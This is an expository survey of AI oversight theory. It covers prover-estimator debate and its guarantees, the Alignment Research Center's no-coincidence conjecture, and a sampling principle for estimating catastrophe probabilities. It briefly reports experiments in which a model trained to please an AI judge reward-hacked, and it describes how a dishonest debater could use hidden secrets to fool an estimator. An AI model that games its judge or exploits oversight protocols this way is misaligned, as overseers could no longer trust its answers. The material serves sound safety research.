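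Writing the argument is the larger burden. A debater that produces a big change to a computer program would have to document how every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even if an argument is short when written for another AI, the version a human can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce. The debaters could expand only the disputed parts of the long version, as in the prime-counting debate, but this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

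### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with this probability gives the prover a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
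2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which imply a new probability for the current claim. The prover gains if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way.
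4. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
5. Once the claims are simple enough, a human judges the last one, and this verdict takes the place of the new probability in step 3.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 30%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. On average, a prover that said "too low" gains half the stake, one that said "too high" loses half, and one that said "about right" gets nothing.

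In the example with 1,000 subclaims, the estimator can give each of them a probability of 99.9% while maintaining that one must be false. The prover then has to find a subclaim for which it can predict whether 99.9% is too high or too low, and it can't do this because it can't locate the flaw either.

### Completeness, soundness and who moves first

The protocol has two guarantees. *Completeness* means that an honest prover does well against any estimator. *Soundness* means that some efficient estimator holds down the earnings of a dishonest prover. If $v$ is the reward for a correct answer in step 1, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are small allowances for error, then in outline:

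$$\exists \text{ prover}\ \ \forall \text{ estimators}:\quad \text{prover's payoff} \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,v$$
$$\forall \text{ provers}\ \ \exists \text{ estimator}:\quad \text{prover's payoff} \le v\cdot\Pr(\text{prover is right}) + \eta$$

The first line holds for most questions, and the second holds on average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. If a prover answers only 70% of the questions correctly, a good estimator limits the prover's average payoff to about $0.7v$, while an honest and fully competent prover can reliably get nearly $v$.

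The argument for completeness is that the honest prover can catch a lying estimator by always picking the subclaim whose probability is furthest from the truth. Eventually the estimator must give roughly correct probabilities, or the human judge steps in. The prover then gains more from the inconsistency than it can have lost in all earlier rounds, because the stakes rise by a large factor each round. The estimator may have unlimited computing power, but the honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument correctly.

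For soundness, the estimator needs probabilities that this particular prover can't tell apart from the truth, but it doesn't need to know which subclaims are true. The prover then gains almost nothing by guessing the direction of the errors, so only the reward from step 1 is left. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an estimator can achieve this with more computation than the prover uses. The extra computation grows with the number of subclaims in each split, roughly as $4^q$ for $q$ subclaims in the 2025 version. The factor is about a million for ten subclaims and impractically large for 1,000, so a prover would have to arrange 1,000 subclaims in several levels of smaller splits.

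The estimator must move second because of the order of quantifiers in the second line. The proof builds the estimator from the prover by playing the prover against itself, so the prover's strategy must be fixed first. The theorem concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the first player chooses the best strategy given that its opponent will see it and respond. Moving first doesn't hurt an honest prover, because its strategy works against every estimator.

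If the estimator had to be fixed before the prover was chosen, the prover could exploit secrets. It could pick two large primes, multiply them, and build its subclaims around the factors of the product. An efficient estimator fixed in advance could not factor the product, so the prover would know in which direction the estimator's probabilities were wrong. The theorem avoids this by letting the estimator depend on the prover and use everything the prover can compute. It gives no guarantee if the prover is a much stronger model whose knowledge the estimator cannot use.

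The 2025 version also addresses how much training is needed. Suppose a full argument has $n^3$ steps and $n$ is 1,000, which makes a billion steps. In ordinary recursive debate, a second debater that picked subclaims at random would find a single flaw about once in a billion debates. Prover-estimator debate was meant to produce a usable difference in reward after about a thousand debates.

### Stability

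Completeness needs one more assumption. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true, and the estimator treats them as independent and gives each a probability of 99%. Its probability that all 100 are true is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore consistently rate the claim as probably false while being off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so an honest prover has no large error to point to.

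Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims only slightly change the probability of the conclusion. A chain of 100 necessary steps is not stable, but a conclusion that needs any three of five independent pieces of evidence is much more robust. If each piece is 99% likely to hold, the conclusion is 99.999% likely to hold. In code review, stability would mean supplying enough tests that the program is probably correct even if the reviewer has doubts about each test.

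The protocol's soundness does not depend on the stability assumption. An honest prover with only a fragile argument may fail to earn its reward, but a dishonest prover gains nothing from fragility. The assumption therefore limits which questions the protocol can answer but does not affect its safety.

That separation breaks down if a prover creates stability by voting. In the 2025 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. The protocol cannot check that the pieces are independent, and here independence matters for safety. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes the danger. If all the pieces share a blind spot that makes them fail together 1% of the time, each piece is still 99% reliable when checked alone, but the vote is only 99% reliable however many pieces there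 are.

### The correction

The first version of the paper defined stability using *conditional* probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true given the answers to the earlier subclaims. This definition broke the main theorem. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version that uses *marginal* probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own.

In this game, conditional probabilities can reward a prover that doesn't know which subclaim is false. Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, so each has a 90% marginal probability of being true. In the 2025 protocol, the estimator gave its probabilities one at a time, and a random draw settled each answer before the next estimate. If the first nine draws come out "true", the estimator has to give the tenth subclaim a probability of zero, because one of the ten must be false.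 But the draws are only simulated answers, and the tenth subclaim is actually true nine times out of ten, so a prover that picks it and says "too low" will usually be right. If the estimator had instead given the marginal probability of 90%, neither "too low" nor "too high" would earn the prover anything on average.

Both definitions translate into plain English as "the argument should not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims". The paper's informal explanation of stability could therefore stay the same, although the theorem held under only one definition.

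### What is unproved about trained debaters

The soundness theorem guarantees that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the estimator by gradient descent, and each step compares the current probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this procedure "cannot be run". Real training would have to find a comparable estimator from the debate rewards alone and also reach the right equilibrium, and nobody has proved that it does either.

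Even at equilibrium, the theorem guarantees only that the prover answers nearly all questions from the training distribution correctly. The judge may still be wrong about a particular debate, and the guarantee doesn't cover questions from a different distribution. It is also unclear how often real arguments are stable, and what happens if human judges make systematic errors.

Experiments have had mixed results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained language models on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. When they trained a single model to please the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and fell. Training by debate could reduce this problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved on consultancy, in which the judge hears only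 one AI, but only if the judge's capability was above a certain threshold. The theorems have no such threshold because their judge never makes a mistake on the final step.

Neither of these experiments directly tests the 2025 theorem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe theirs as the first end-to-end implementation of prover-estimator debate, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

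The theoretical results differ mainly in whose computing time they limit:

| Version | Judge | Honest side | Dishonest side | Main assumptions | What the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (Irving and colleagues) | Polynomial time | Unlimited | Unlimited | Optimal play | All of PSPACE |
| Debate with few bits read (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) | Reads on the order of $\log n$ bits | Unlimited | Unlimited | Optimal play | All of PSPACE/poly |
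| Original debate with a limited honest side (Barnes and Christiano) | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | May obfuscate | None; an informal argument | Essentially no more than MA |
| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) | A constant number of human judgements, for fixed $K$ | Polynomial time | Unlimited | The debater can write out the whole argument, and the answer is not too sensitive to single judgements | Problems whose solutions a human could check by reading an argument of polynomial length |
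| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025, corrected 2026) | A human judges one simple claim at the end | The prover can answer its own subclaims; the estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover | An estimator may be unlimited; a prover may not | Stability, for completeness only; the estimator moves second | Problems with checkable proofs of both "yes" and "no" and a stable argument, on average over a distribution |

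## Excluding trivial solutions: explanations for surprising circuits

The Alignment Research Center believes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. It has tried to state this belief as a conjecture about an efficient verifier that is given a circuit and a supporting string π. Unlike in a debate, no opponent tries to expose bad arguments. The early drafts had *trivial solutions*, which satisfied the wording of a statement without capturing the intuition behind it. A draft can also be trivially false, for a reason unrelated to explanations.

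### Reasons that are not proofs

Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians often believe unproved statements, such as that every digit is equally common in the decimals of pi. He answered that there is no sign of a reason for an imbalance, and that an imbalance without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence.

A reason in this sense can fall short of a proof. Up to a given number, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Up to 100, for example, 13 primes leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a rough explanation for this apparent coincidence, which is that the squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1 and take up part of that group's share. When the Alignment Research Center discussed this example in 2025, the only known proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

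The Center cares about the principle because a trained neural network also does something surprising. It predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. The Center wants a complete explanation of this, even if no human could understand it. An algorithm would use the explanation to flag anomalies or estimate the risk of rare failures. The Center believes such explanations exist because it believes Gowers's principle. It formulated its conjecture in 2023. Eric Neyman published the conjecture for the Center in February 2025 and added that a refutation might lead the Center to change its research direction.

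### Versions that are true but too easy

Defining an explanation as a short description would not exclude trivial explanations. Suppose one circuit in $2^{50}$ has some easily defined property. Someone could list the circuits with the property and identify each by its position, which takes about 50 fewer bits than identifying it among all circuits. So every circuit with such a rare property has an unusually short description, as Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center points out. But decoding the description means searching through all the circuits, and the search doesn't show why this one has the property.

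Requiring an efficient verifier excludes this solution, but the statement can still be too easy. The Center's researchers first tried it on triangles in random graphs. Take three groups of 10,000 points, and connect each pair of points from different groups with probability 1%. The graph will have about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. The researchers showed that for large enough graphs, some π always lets a verifier recognise such an excess in time proportional to the number of connections. The tight time limit matters because a verifier allowed polynomial time could just count the triangles. A graph with that many triangles must have a large-scale pattern in its connections, and π can describe the pattern with one number per point. The researchers concluded that the domain was too simple for the result to be interesting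 and moved on to circuits.

### Circuits that always output 1

The first draft of the conjecture for circuits was that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$ such that every circuit that always outputs 1 has a polynomial-length string π that makes $V$ accept, while 99% of random circuits have no such string.

This depends on what a random circuit is. Suppose each layer consists of AND and OR gates that read random wires from the layer before, with NOT gates inserted at random. If two inputs produce different values on half the wires of one layer, they differ on average on 37.5% of the wires in the next layer and about 30% in the one after that. Once two inputs produce the same values throughout a layer, they do so in every later layer. In a deep enough circuit this happens to all inputs, so the output is constant, and about half of these circuits always output 1. $V$ would have to accept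 all of those and also reject 99% of random circuits, which is impossible. So the draft is false for this distribution, whether or not explanations exist.

If someone found a distribution under which random circuits behave like random functions, $V$ could run the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accept if every output is 1. It would accept every circuit that always outputs 1, but only about one in 128 random circuits. The draft conjecture would be true even though $V$ never reads π.

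### Circuits that never output all zeros

The next draft was about circuits with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits, and replaced "always outputs 1" with "never outputs all zeros". If the outputs were random, each input would give all zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so about $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ inputs would do so.

Sampling no longer helps the verifier. For $n = 100$, a random function outputs all zeros on about $10^{30}$ inputs, but a verifier that tried a billion inputs would almost certainly miss them all. It would then accept nearly every random circuit.

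However, deep random circuits are still usually constant. A constant circuit outputs the same $n$-bit string for every input, and this string is very unlikely to be all zeros. Nearly every deep random circuit therefore has the supposedly surprising property, so the draft is false again.

### Reversible circuits

The Center's solution was to use *reversible* circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, flips its third bit if the first two are both 1. Different inputs to a reversible circuit always give different outputs, so the circuit can't be constant and instead permutes the set of all input strings. Theorists conjecture that random reversible circuits of modest depth are *pseudorandom*, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish them from random permutations.

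A reversible circuit has as many output bits as input bits. To get the same arithmetic as in the previous draft, the Center gives the circuit $3n$ bits, fixes the last $n$ input bits to zero, and looks only at the last $n$ output bits. Call the circuit *zero-avoiding* if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives a reversible circuit $C$ and a string π, such that:

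- for every zero-avoiding $C$, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of $C$ with $V(C, \pi) = 1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, there is no such π.

The choice of gates still matters. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps an all-zero input to an all-zero output, so it is never zero-avoiding. If only such circuits were allowed, the first condition would apply to no circuit, and a verifier that always rejects would satisfy the conjecture. The Center suggests circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates each, where each gate is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits and the wires are assigned to gates at random.

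### How unlikely is a zero-avoiding circuit?

Let $n = 10$. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. Under a random permutation, each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of hits is about 1,024. The chance of no hits at all is roughly

$$(1 - 2^{-10})^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-1024} \approx 10^{-445}.$$

This chance is small for one circuit, but for $n = 10$ the Center's recipe can produce more than $10^{6000}$ circuits, so by the same estimate a huge number would be zero-avoiding by luck. The conjecture is about larger $n$, because the chance shrinks as $e^{-2^n}$ while the number of circuits grows much more slowly. For $n = 20$ there are fewer than $2^{250{,}000}$ circuits, each with a chance of about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$, so luck should not produce even one.

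Yet zero-avoiding circuits exist for every $n$. A circuit that applies a NOT gate to each bit is zero-avoiding because it turns the final zeros into ones. The Center infers that any large zero-avoiding circuit has some special structure that explains the property, as the NOT circuit does.

Comparing the chance with the number of circuits also helps to answer an objection based on Stephen Wolfram's argument that many facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. If he is right, some surprising facts may not have a reason. The Center's researchers agree that many facts don't need one. If a mathematician looks at 1,000 statements that each have a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true, and those ten need no explanation. The principle covers only coincidences that are too unlikely for the number of places where they could have occurred. Someone who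 accepts Wolfram's view can still doubt that such extreme coincidences always have short explanations.

### What the conditions require

The limit on the length of π excludes a complete table of outputs, which would have $2^{200}$ rows for $n = 100$. The second condition excludes a verifier that accepts everything.

The first condition is a worst-case claim, so it covers deliberately obfuscated circuits. These aren't obvious counterexamples, because π has to exist even if nobody can find it. Whoever obfuscated the circuit could supply the original, an explanation of it, and a record of the steps that disguised it.

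The verifier also has to accept some circuits that are not zero-avoiding. Consider circuits that leave the first $n$ bits alone and scramble the other $2n$ bits with no visible pattern. Since the first $n$ bits make no difference, only $2^n$ cases matter. Each gives a hit with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of hits is one, and about 37% of such circuits have none. These are zero-avoiding by chance, with no further explanation, but the first condition still requires $V$ to accept them. The only relevant fact π can contain is that the circuit leaves the first $n$ bits alone. This is equally true of the 63% that are not zero-avoiding, so $V$ will accept many of those as well.

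At best, π shows that the circuit is unusual in a way that makes it unsurprising that the circuit is zero-avoiding. It does not prove that the circuit has this property. π is therefore weaker than what most people mean by an explanation, but it is close to what Gowers's principle requires, because the property no longer looks like an outrageous coincidence.

### Why 99% and not 100%

If $V$ accepted only zero-avoiding circuits, π would be a proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which the Center, like most complexity theorists, believes is false.

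The reason is that any circuit $D$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit can be turned into a question about zero-avoidance. We can build a reversible circuit that reads three strings $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $n$ bits each. It leaves all three unchanged if $D(x) = 1$, and flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x) = 0$. When $z$ is all zeros, the output ends in $n$ zeros exactly if $D(x) = 1$. So the new circuit is zero-avoiding if and only if $D$ is *unsatisfiable*, meaning it never outputs 1. Short proofs of zero-avoidance would therefore give short proofs of unsatisfiability, which would imply NP = coNP. The Center's footnote on this argument has "satisfiable" where it needs "unsatisfiable". The construction is right, but as printed the argument would show that the problem is hard for NP instead of coNP.

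The second condition of the 100% version must also be limited to circuits that are not zero-avoiding. If "99% of random circuits" just became "100% of random circuits", the two conditions would contradict each other, because some random circuits are zero-avoiding and $V$ must accept them. Limiting the condition this way makes no difference to the 99% version as long as zero-avoiding circuits are rare. The Center's researchers are happy with either wording, and say they would have to abandon the conjecture if zero-avoiding circuits turned out to be common.

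The difference between 99% and 100% matters because typical random objects have regularities that a few exceptions lack. For example, almost every long random string of bits is between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but a string of all zeros is also possible. At 99%, $V$ only has to detect that a circuit looks non-random in a way that could make it zero-avoiding, while at 100% it has to determine whether the circuit is zero-avoiding.

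### Shorter explanations and fewer errors

The Center thinks the conjecture is probably still true if π must be *quasi-linear* in length, meaning no longer than the circuit apart from logarithmic factors. This limit would matter in practice because if π could be as long as the square of the circuit's size, a circuit with a billion gates might need an explanation of $10^{18}$ symbols.

The 99% figure is a convenience, and the Center suspects that it could be much higher. De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows how to raise it under an extra assumption. Suppose a verifier $V$ satisfies the conjecture, and call a circuit a *false alarm* if $V$ accepts it for some π even though it is not zero-avoiding. The π that $V$ accepts, together with an input that gives a hit, is a short proof that a circuit is a false alarm. By standard results on NP, an efficient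 procedure $f$ can therefore translate any circuit $C$ into a circuit $f(C)$ that is zero-avoiding exactly when $C$ is not a false alarm.

The new verifier requires two strings, one that makes $V$ accept $C$ and one that makes $V$ accept $f(C)$. If $C$ is zero-avoiding, $f(C)$ is too, and both strings exist. If $C$ is a false alarm, $f(C)$ is not zero-avoiding, so $V$ may well reject it. The extra assumption, which de Bona calls Reduction-Regularity, is roughly that $f$ can be chosen so that $V$ rejects at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ of these translated circuits. Each round then multiplies the rate of false alarms by at most $1 - \delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, 88 rounds are enough to reduce the rate from one in a hundred to one in a million.

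The running time stays polynomial for any fixed error rate, but it can become impractically long. If $f$ takes quadratic time, de Bona's bound on the exponent of the running time doubles with every round. The assumption is also open to doubt, because translated circuits are not random and might share the structure that makes $V$ err. De Bona finds the assumption reasonable, since a translation that goes through other problems would probably remove such structure. In the discussion of *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Jacob Hilton of the Center did not see why the assumption should hold, although he found the stronger conjecture plausible in itself.

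A version of the argument with much slower growth in running time would imply an implausible result. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a low enough error rate means no errors at all. If $V$ could reach that rate in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP.

### Random neural networks

The Center chose reversible circuits for convenience, but it wants to explain neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) ask which random networks could replace the circuits. The difficulty is that a deep random network, like a random circuit of AND and OR gates, may give nearly the same output for every input.

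Whether it does so depends on the *activation function* σ, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson study very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights. Outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth increases exactly when σ is nonlinear and

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}[\sigma(z)] = 0,$$

so that σ averages zero when its input follows a standard normal distribution. (The inputs must not be multiples of each other.)

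The mean of σ matters because two inputs whose signals are uncorrelated at one layer have correlation $\mathbb E[\sigma]^2 / \mathbb E[\sigma^2]$ at the next, which is zero only if the mean is zero. Otherwise every layer adds a component that all inputs share. For the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the new correlation is 0.32. A correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three ReLU layers and eventually approaches 1. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.4, from ReLU gives it zero mean, and the same correlation then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29. The function tanh already has zero mean.

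Dunbar and Aaronson therefore state a conjecture for tanh networks. The surprising property is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As in the Center's conjecture, there should be a polynomial-time verifier that accepts each network with the property when given a suitable π, but rejects 99% of random networks whatever π it is given.

As printed, though, their conjecture gives the network $n$ input bits and $n$ outputs. Each of the $2^n$ possible inputs has a $2^{-n}$ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of inputs that produce one is 1. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input, and a verifier that accepts all of these can't reject 99% of random networks. This version is therefore probably false for a trivial reason. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the written version of an October 2025 talk,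 Aaronson gives the network $2n$ input bits instead. The expected number of such inputs is then $2^n$, so having none is a real coincidence.

The theorem supports this version less strongly than one would like. The estimate $e^{-2^n}$ assumes that all the outputs are independent, but pairwise independence alone would guarantee only that the chance of no hits is at most $2^{-n}$. Dunbar and Aaronson's result also applies only to networks whose width grows exponentially with depth, and the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only polynomially. For random reversible circuits of polynomial size, other researchers have proved that this dependence is exponentially small.

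| Statement about explanations | Status |
|---|---|
| Every circuit with a rare, easily defined property has an unusually short description. | True, but decoding may take an exhaustive search. |
| Large random graphs with far too many triangles have explanations that a verifier can check in linear time. | True, but the domain is too simple. |
| Circuits that always output 1 have checkable explanations, and 99% of random circuits don't. | False if random circuits are usually constant. True if they behave like random functions, because seven test inputs are enough. |
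| The same for circuits that never output all zeros. | False if random circuits are usually constant. |
| The same for zero-avoiding circuits made only of Toffoli gates. | True, because there are none. |
| The same for zero-avoiding circuits made of all reversible three-bit gates. | Open. This is the Center's conjecture. |
| The same, with no false alarms. | Equivalent to NP = coNP, so probably false. |
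| The same for tanh networks that never give an all-negative output. | Probably false with $n$ input bits and open with $2n$. |

### True for the wrong reason, or beyond proof

The Center thinks its conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason, because a single clever verifier would make it true, even if that verifier's π didn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. The conjecture is false only if every possible verifier fails. If someone found an improved kind of sampling that satisfied both conditions, the Center would revise the statement again.

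The Center expects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, meaning that it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of set theory. A proof that some $V$ works would have to rule out the possibility that luck produces infinitely many zero-avoiding circuits that $V$ misses. Finitely many would be acceptable, because $V$ could include a list of them. Estimates like the one for $n = 20$ make an infinite number extremely unlikely, but they are not proofs, and the Center doubts that a proof exists. It still thinks that finding a specific verifier that probably satisfies the conjecture is realistic. Even without a proof, such a verifier would be valuable as a formal language for heuristic arguments.

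Refuting the conjecture would be hard too. A refutation would have to show indirectly that every verifier fails on some zero-avoiding circuit. It couldn't give a general proof that a family of such circuits is zero-avoiding, because that proof could itself serve as π. Assuming that zero-avoiding circuits are rare, a refutation would also show that NP and coNP are different. That would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

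In late October 2026, 许 (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that an OpenAI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a basic problem in NP takes exponential time to solve. P versus NP was still open at the time. A faster algorithm for the problem doesn't by itself provide short explanations for zero-avoiding circuits, and the no-coincidence conjecture appears to be open as of December 2026. An OpenAI model did refute another of the Center's conjectures, about estimators that beat random sampling, but Hilton and colleagues regard that result as only a small reason to doubt the conjectures the Center holds more deeply.

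De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, as do many of the theoretical computer scientists who have discussed it with the Center. Aaronson is also sceptical. He suspects that when a random network has the surprising property, the default may be that it has it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". In the conjecture's favour, the Center's researchers have generated small zero-avoiding circuits at random and found that the reason they avoid zero was obvious from looking at them. This is mild support at best, since a small circuit has little room for a reason that is hard to find.

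By 2026 the Center had moved on to asking what form π should take. Winer's best guess is some kind of compressed description that doesn't take too long to unpack. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determines every weight of the game-playing network AlphaZero. But running that program means repeating the whole training process, so π might also include longer programs that produce the same weights faster. Winer says many of these ideas are half-baked because the Center doesn't completely understand even one non-trivial case. He thinks solving some simple cases would help enormously, and that continued failure to solve them would be a serious warning sign.

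## Toy instances: estimating a network's average output without sampling

Researchers also choose which simple cases to solve first. A *toy instance* is a special case of a general claim that is small enough to solve but keeps some of the general difficulty. Its solution shouldn't be trivial, and researchers should be able to name that difficulty. Otherwise they can't tell what a solution has taught them. The Alignment Research Center proved a result about triangles in random graphs, but the result kept too little of the difficulty to be interesting.

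Since 2025 the Center has taken most of its toy instances from another claim, the matching sampling principle (MSP). Under the MSP, as under the no-coincidence conjecture, computations have explanations π, but here an algorithm uses π to estimate a network's average output.

### The general claim

The ultimate goal is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a detector reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average output of the model and detector together is then the probability of catastrophe, which developers could train the model to reduce. Sampling is far too slow for estimating this probability if catastrophes are rare.

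The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how structure helps. The detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas seeing one catastrophe takes about $10^{18}$. (Three million is a bare minimum, since a million samples contain only one such event on average. A hundred times as many would give each probability to within about 10%.)

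The general claim is about a network $M_\theta$ with architecture $M$ and parameters θ. An estimator $G_M$ receives θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. In the Center's first version, the quantifiers come in this order:

$$\forall M\ \exists G_M\ \forall\theta\ \exists\pi\ \forall\varepsilon>0.$$

The explanation can be at most a constant factor longer than θ, and the estimator must meet three requirements:

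- It runs in time $O(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$, which is what it takes to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.
- Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$, the expected squared error of averaging that many runs.
- It is "mechanistic".

For ε = 0.01, the estimator gets as much time as 10,000 runs of the network and must be as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples. Because π comes before ε in the statement, the same explanation must work for every level of precision.

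The error bound is easy to meet when events are rare. If the true probability is $10^{-18}$, an estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of $10^{-36}$, which satisfies the bound for any budget below about $10^{18}$ samples. So matching sampling would not be very useful in itself. The Center hopes that a mechanistic estimator matching sampling for all parameters will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but the MSP doesn't guarantee this.

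Demanding a large improvement over sampling on every circuit would be unrealistic. For example, if a circuit's output depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits, with no pattern in how it depends on them, there are 1,024 cases. An estimator with time for 512 runs can check half of them and assume the rest are evenly split between 0 and 1. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that from sampling with the same number of runs, which is a modest improvement.

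### Advice that contains the answer

The first version has a trivial solution: π can state the network's average output, and $G_M$ can copy it.

The Center's repair is to split the network's input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The estimator must now answer a different question for each context, namely the average output over $x$ with $c$ held fixed, and π has to be the same for all of them. The error requirement becomes

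$$\mathbb E_c\big[(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

With 100 context bits, there are $2^{100}$ averages, far too many to list in π. An explanation of how the network works would help with all of them.

The repaired MSP requires the estimator to be accurate for every setting of the parameters, but only on average over random contexts. Requiring accuracy for every context would be too strong, because $c$ could be a program that the network runs on $x$. The explanation can't depend on $c$, so the estimator would have to work for any program without an explanation of that program.

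### Explanations that training can find

An explanation that nobody can find is useless for checking a real model. The Center therefore has a second version, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into parameters. For every $T$, there must be an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$. The error bound now averages over seeds as well as contexts.

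Since $E$ gets the seed, it can follow every step of training and build the explanation as the structure appears. If $E$ takes exactly as long as $T$, the total compute doubles, which the Center considers a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

The original version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited computing power, so $T$ can pick the worst possible parameters and $E$ can pick the most helpful explanation. The Center expects that for any limit on $T$'s time or memory, some $E$ within the same limit will succeed. This is much stronger than the claim that explanations exist, and it is close to a claim that Christiano considers less likely than not.

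### Does the advice have to be checkable?

In the no-coincidence conjecture, π must persuade a verifier. The MSP has no such condition, so $G_M$ may simply trust what π tells it.

The Center defends this with an example. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random parameter settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. $E$ can detect from the search that the parameters are lucky, but it has no short proof of this, so it can only assert it in π without proof. The unproven assertion is harmless in the train-and-explain version because the error bound covers the whole method, including $E$ and any mistakes it makes.

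Requiring the advice to be checkable would make the estimator much slower. A search through all settings of θ can find very unlucky ones, and an estimator that has to rule out such a setting itself takes about |θ| times as long. For a network described by a million bits, that is about a million times the original running time. The Center doubts that this would be feasible in practice.

### Testing the word "mechanistic"

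Only the requirement that $G_M$ be mechanistic still lacks a definition. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, explains the idea by asking for the average of a simple function over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. The function is +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors are counted, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.

Suppose we choose 1,000 numbers at random from a list of $2^{30}$, each either +1 or −1, and 520 of them are +1. A sampling estimator gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumptions that both values are equally common and that one number's value gives no information about another's. It can check the same 1,000 numbers, but it only adds them up and assumes that the rest cancel out, so its estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

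If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically around 0.00003 in size. The mechanistic estimate is off by about that much, while the sampling estimate is typically off by 0.03, a thousand times more.

Both estimators use the same numbers and can choose them at random, so "uses no random sampling" is not the right definition, though the Center suggests it as a rule of thumb. Winer's own formula is that an estimator should never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the whole model, its parts, and anything built from them. Because the rule is about the reasoning behind an estimator, it is hard to turn into a test that a computer could apply.

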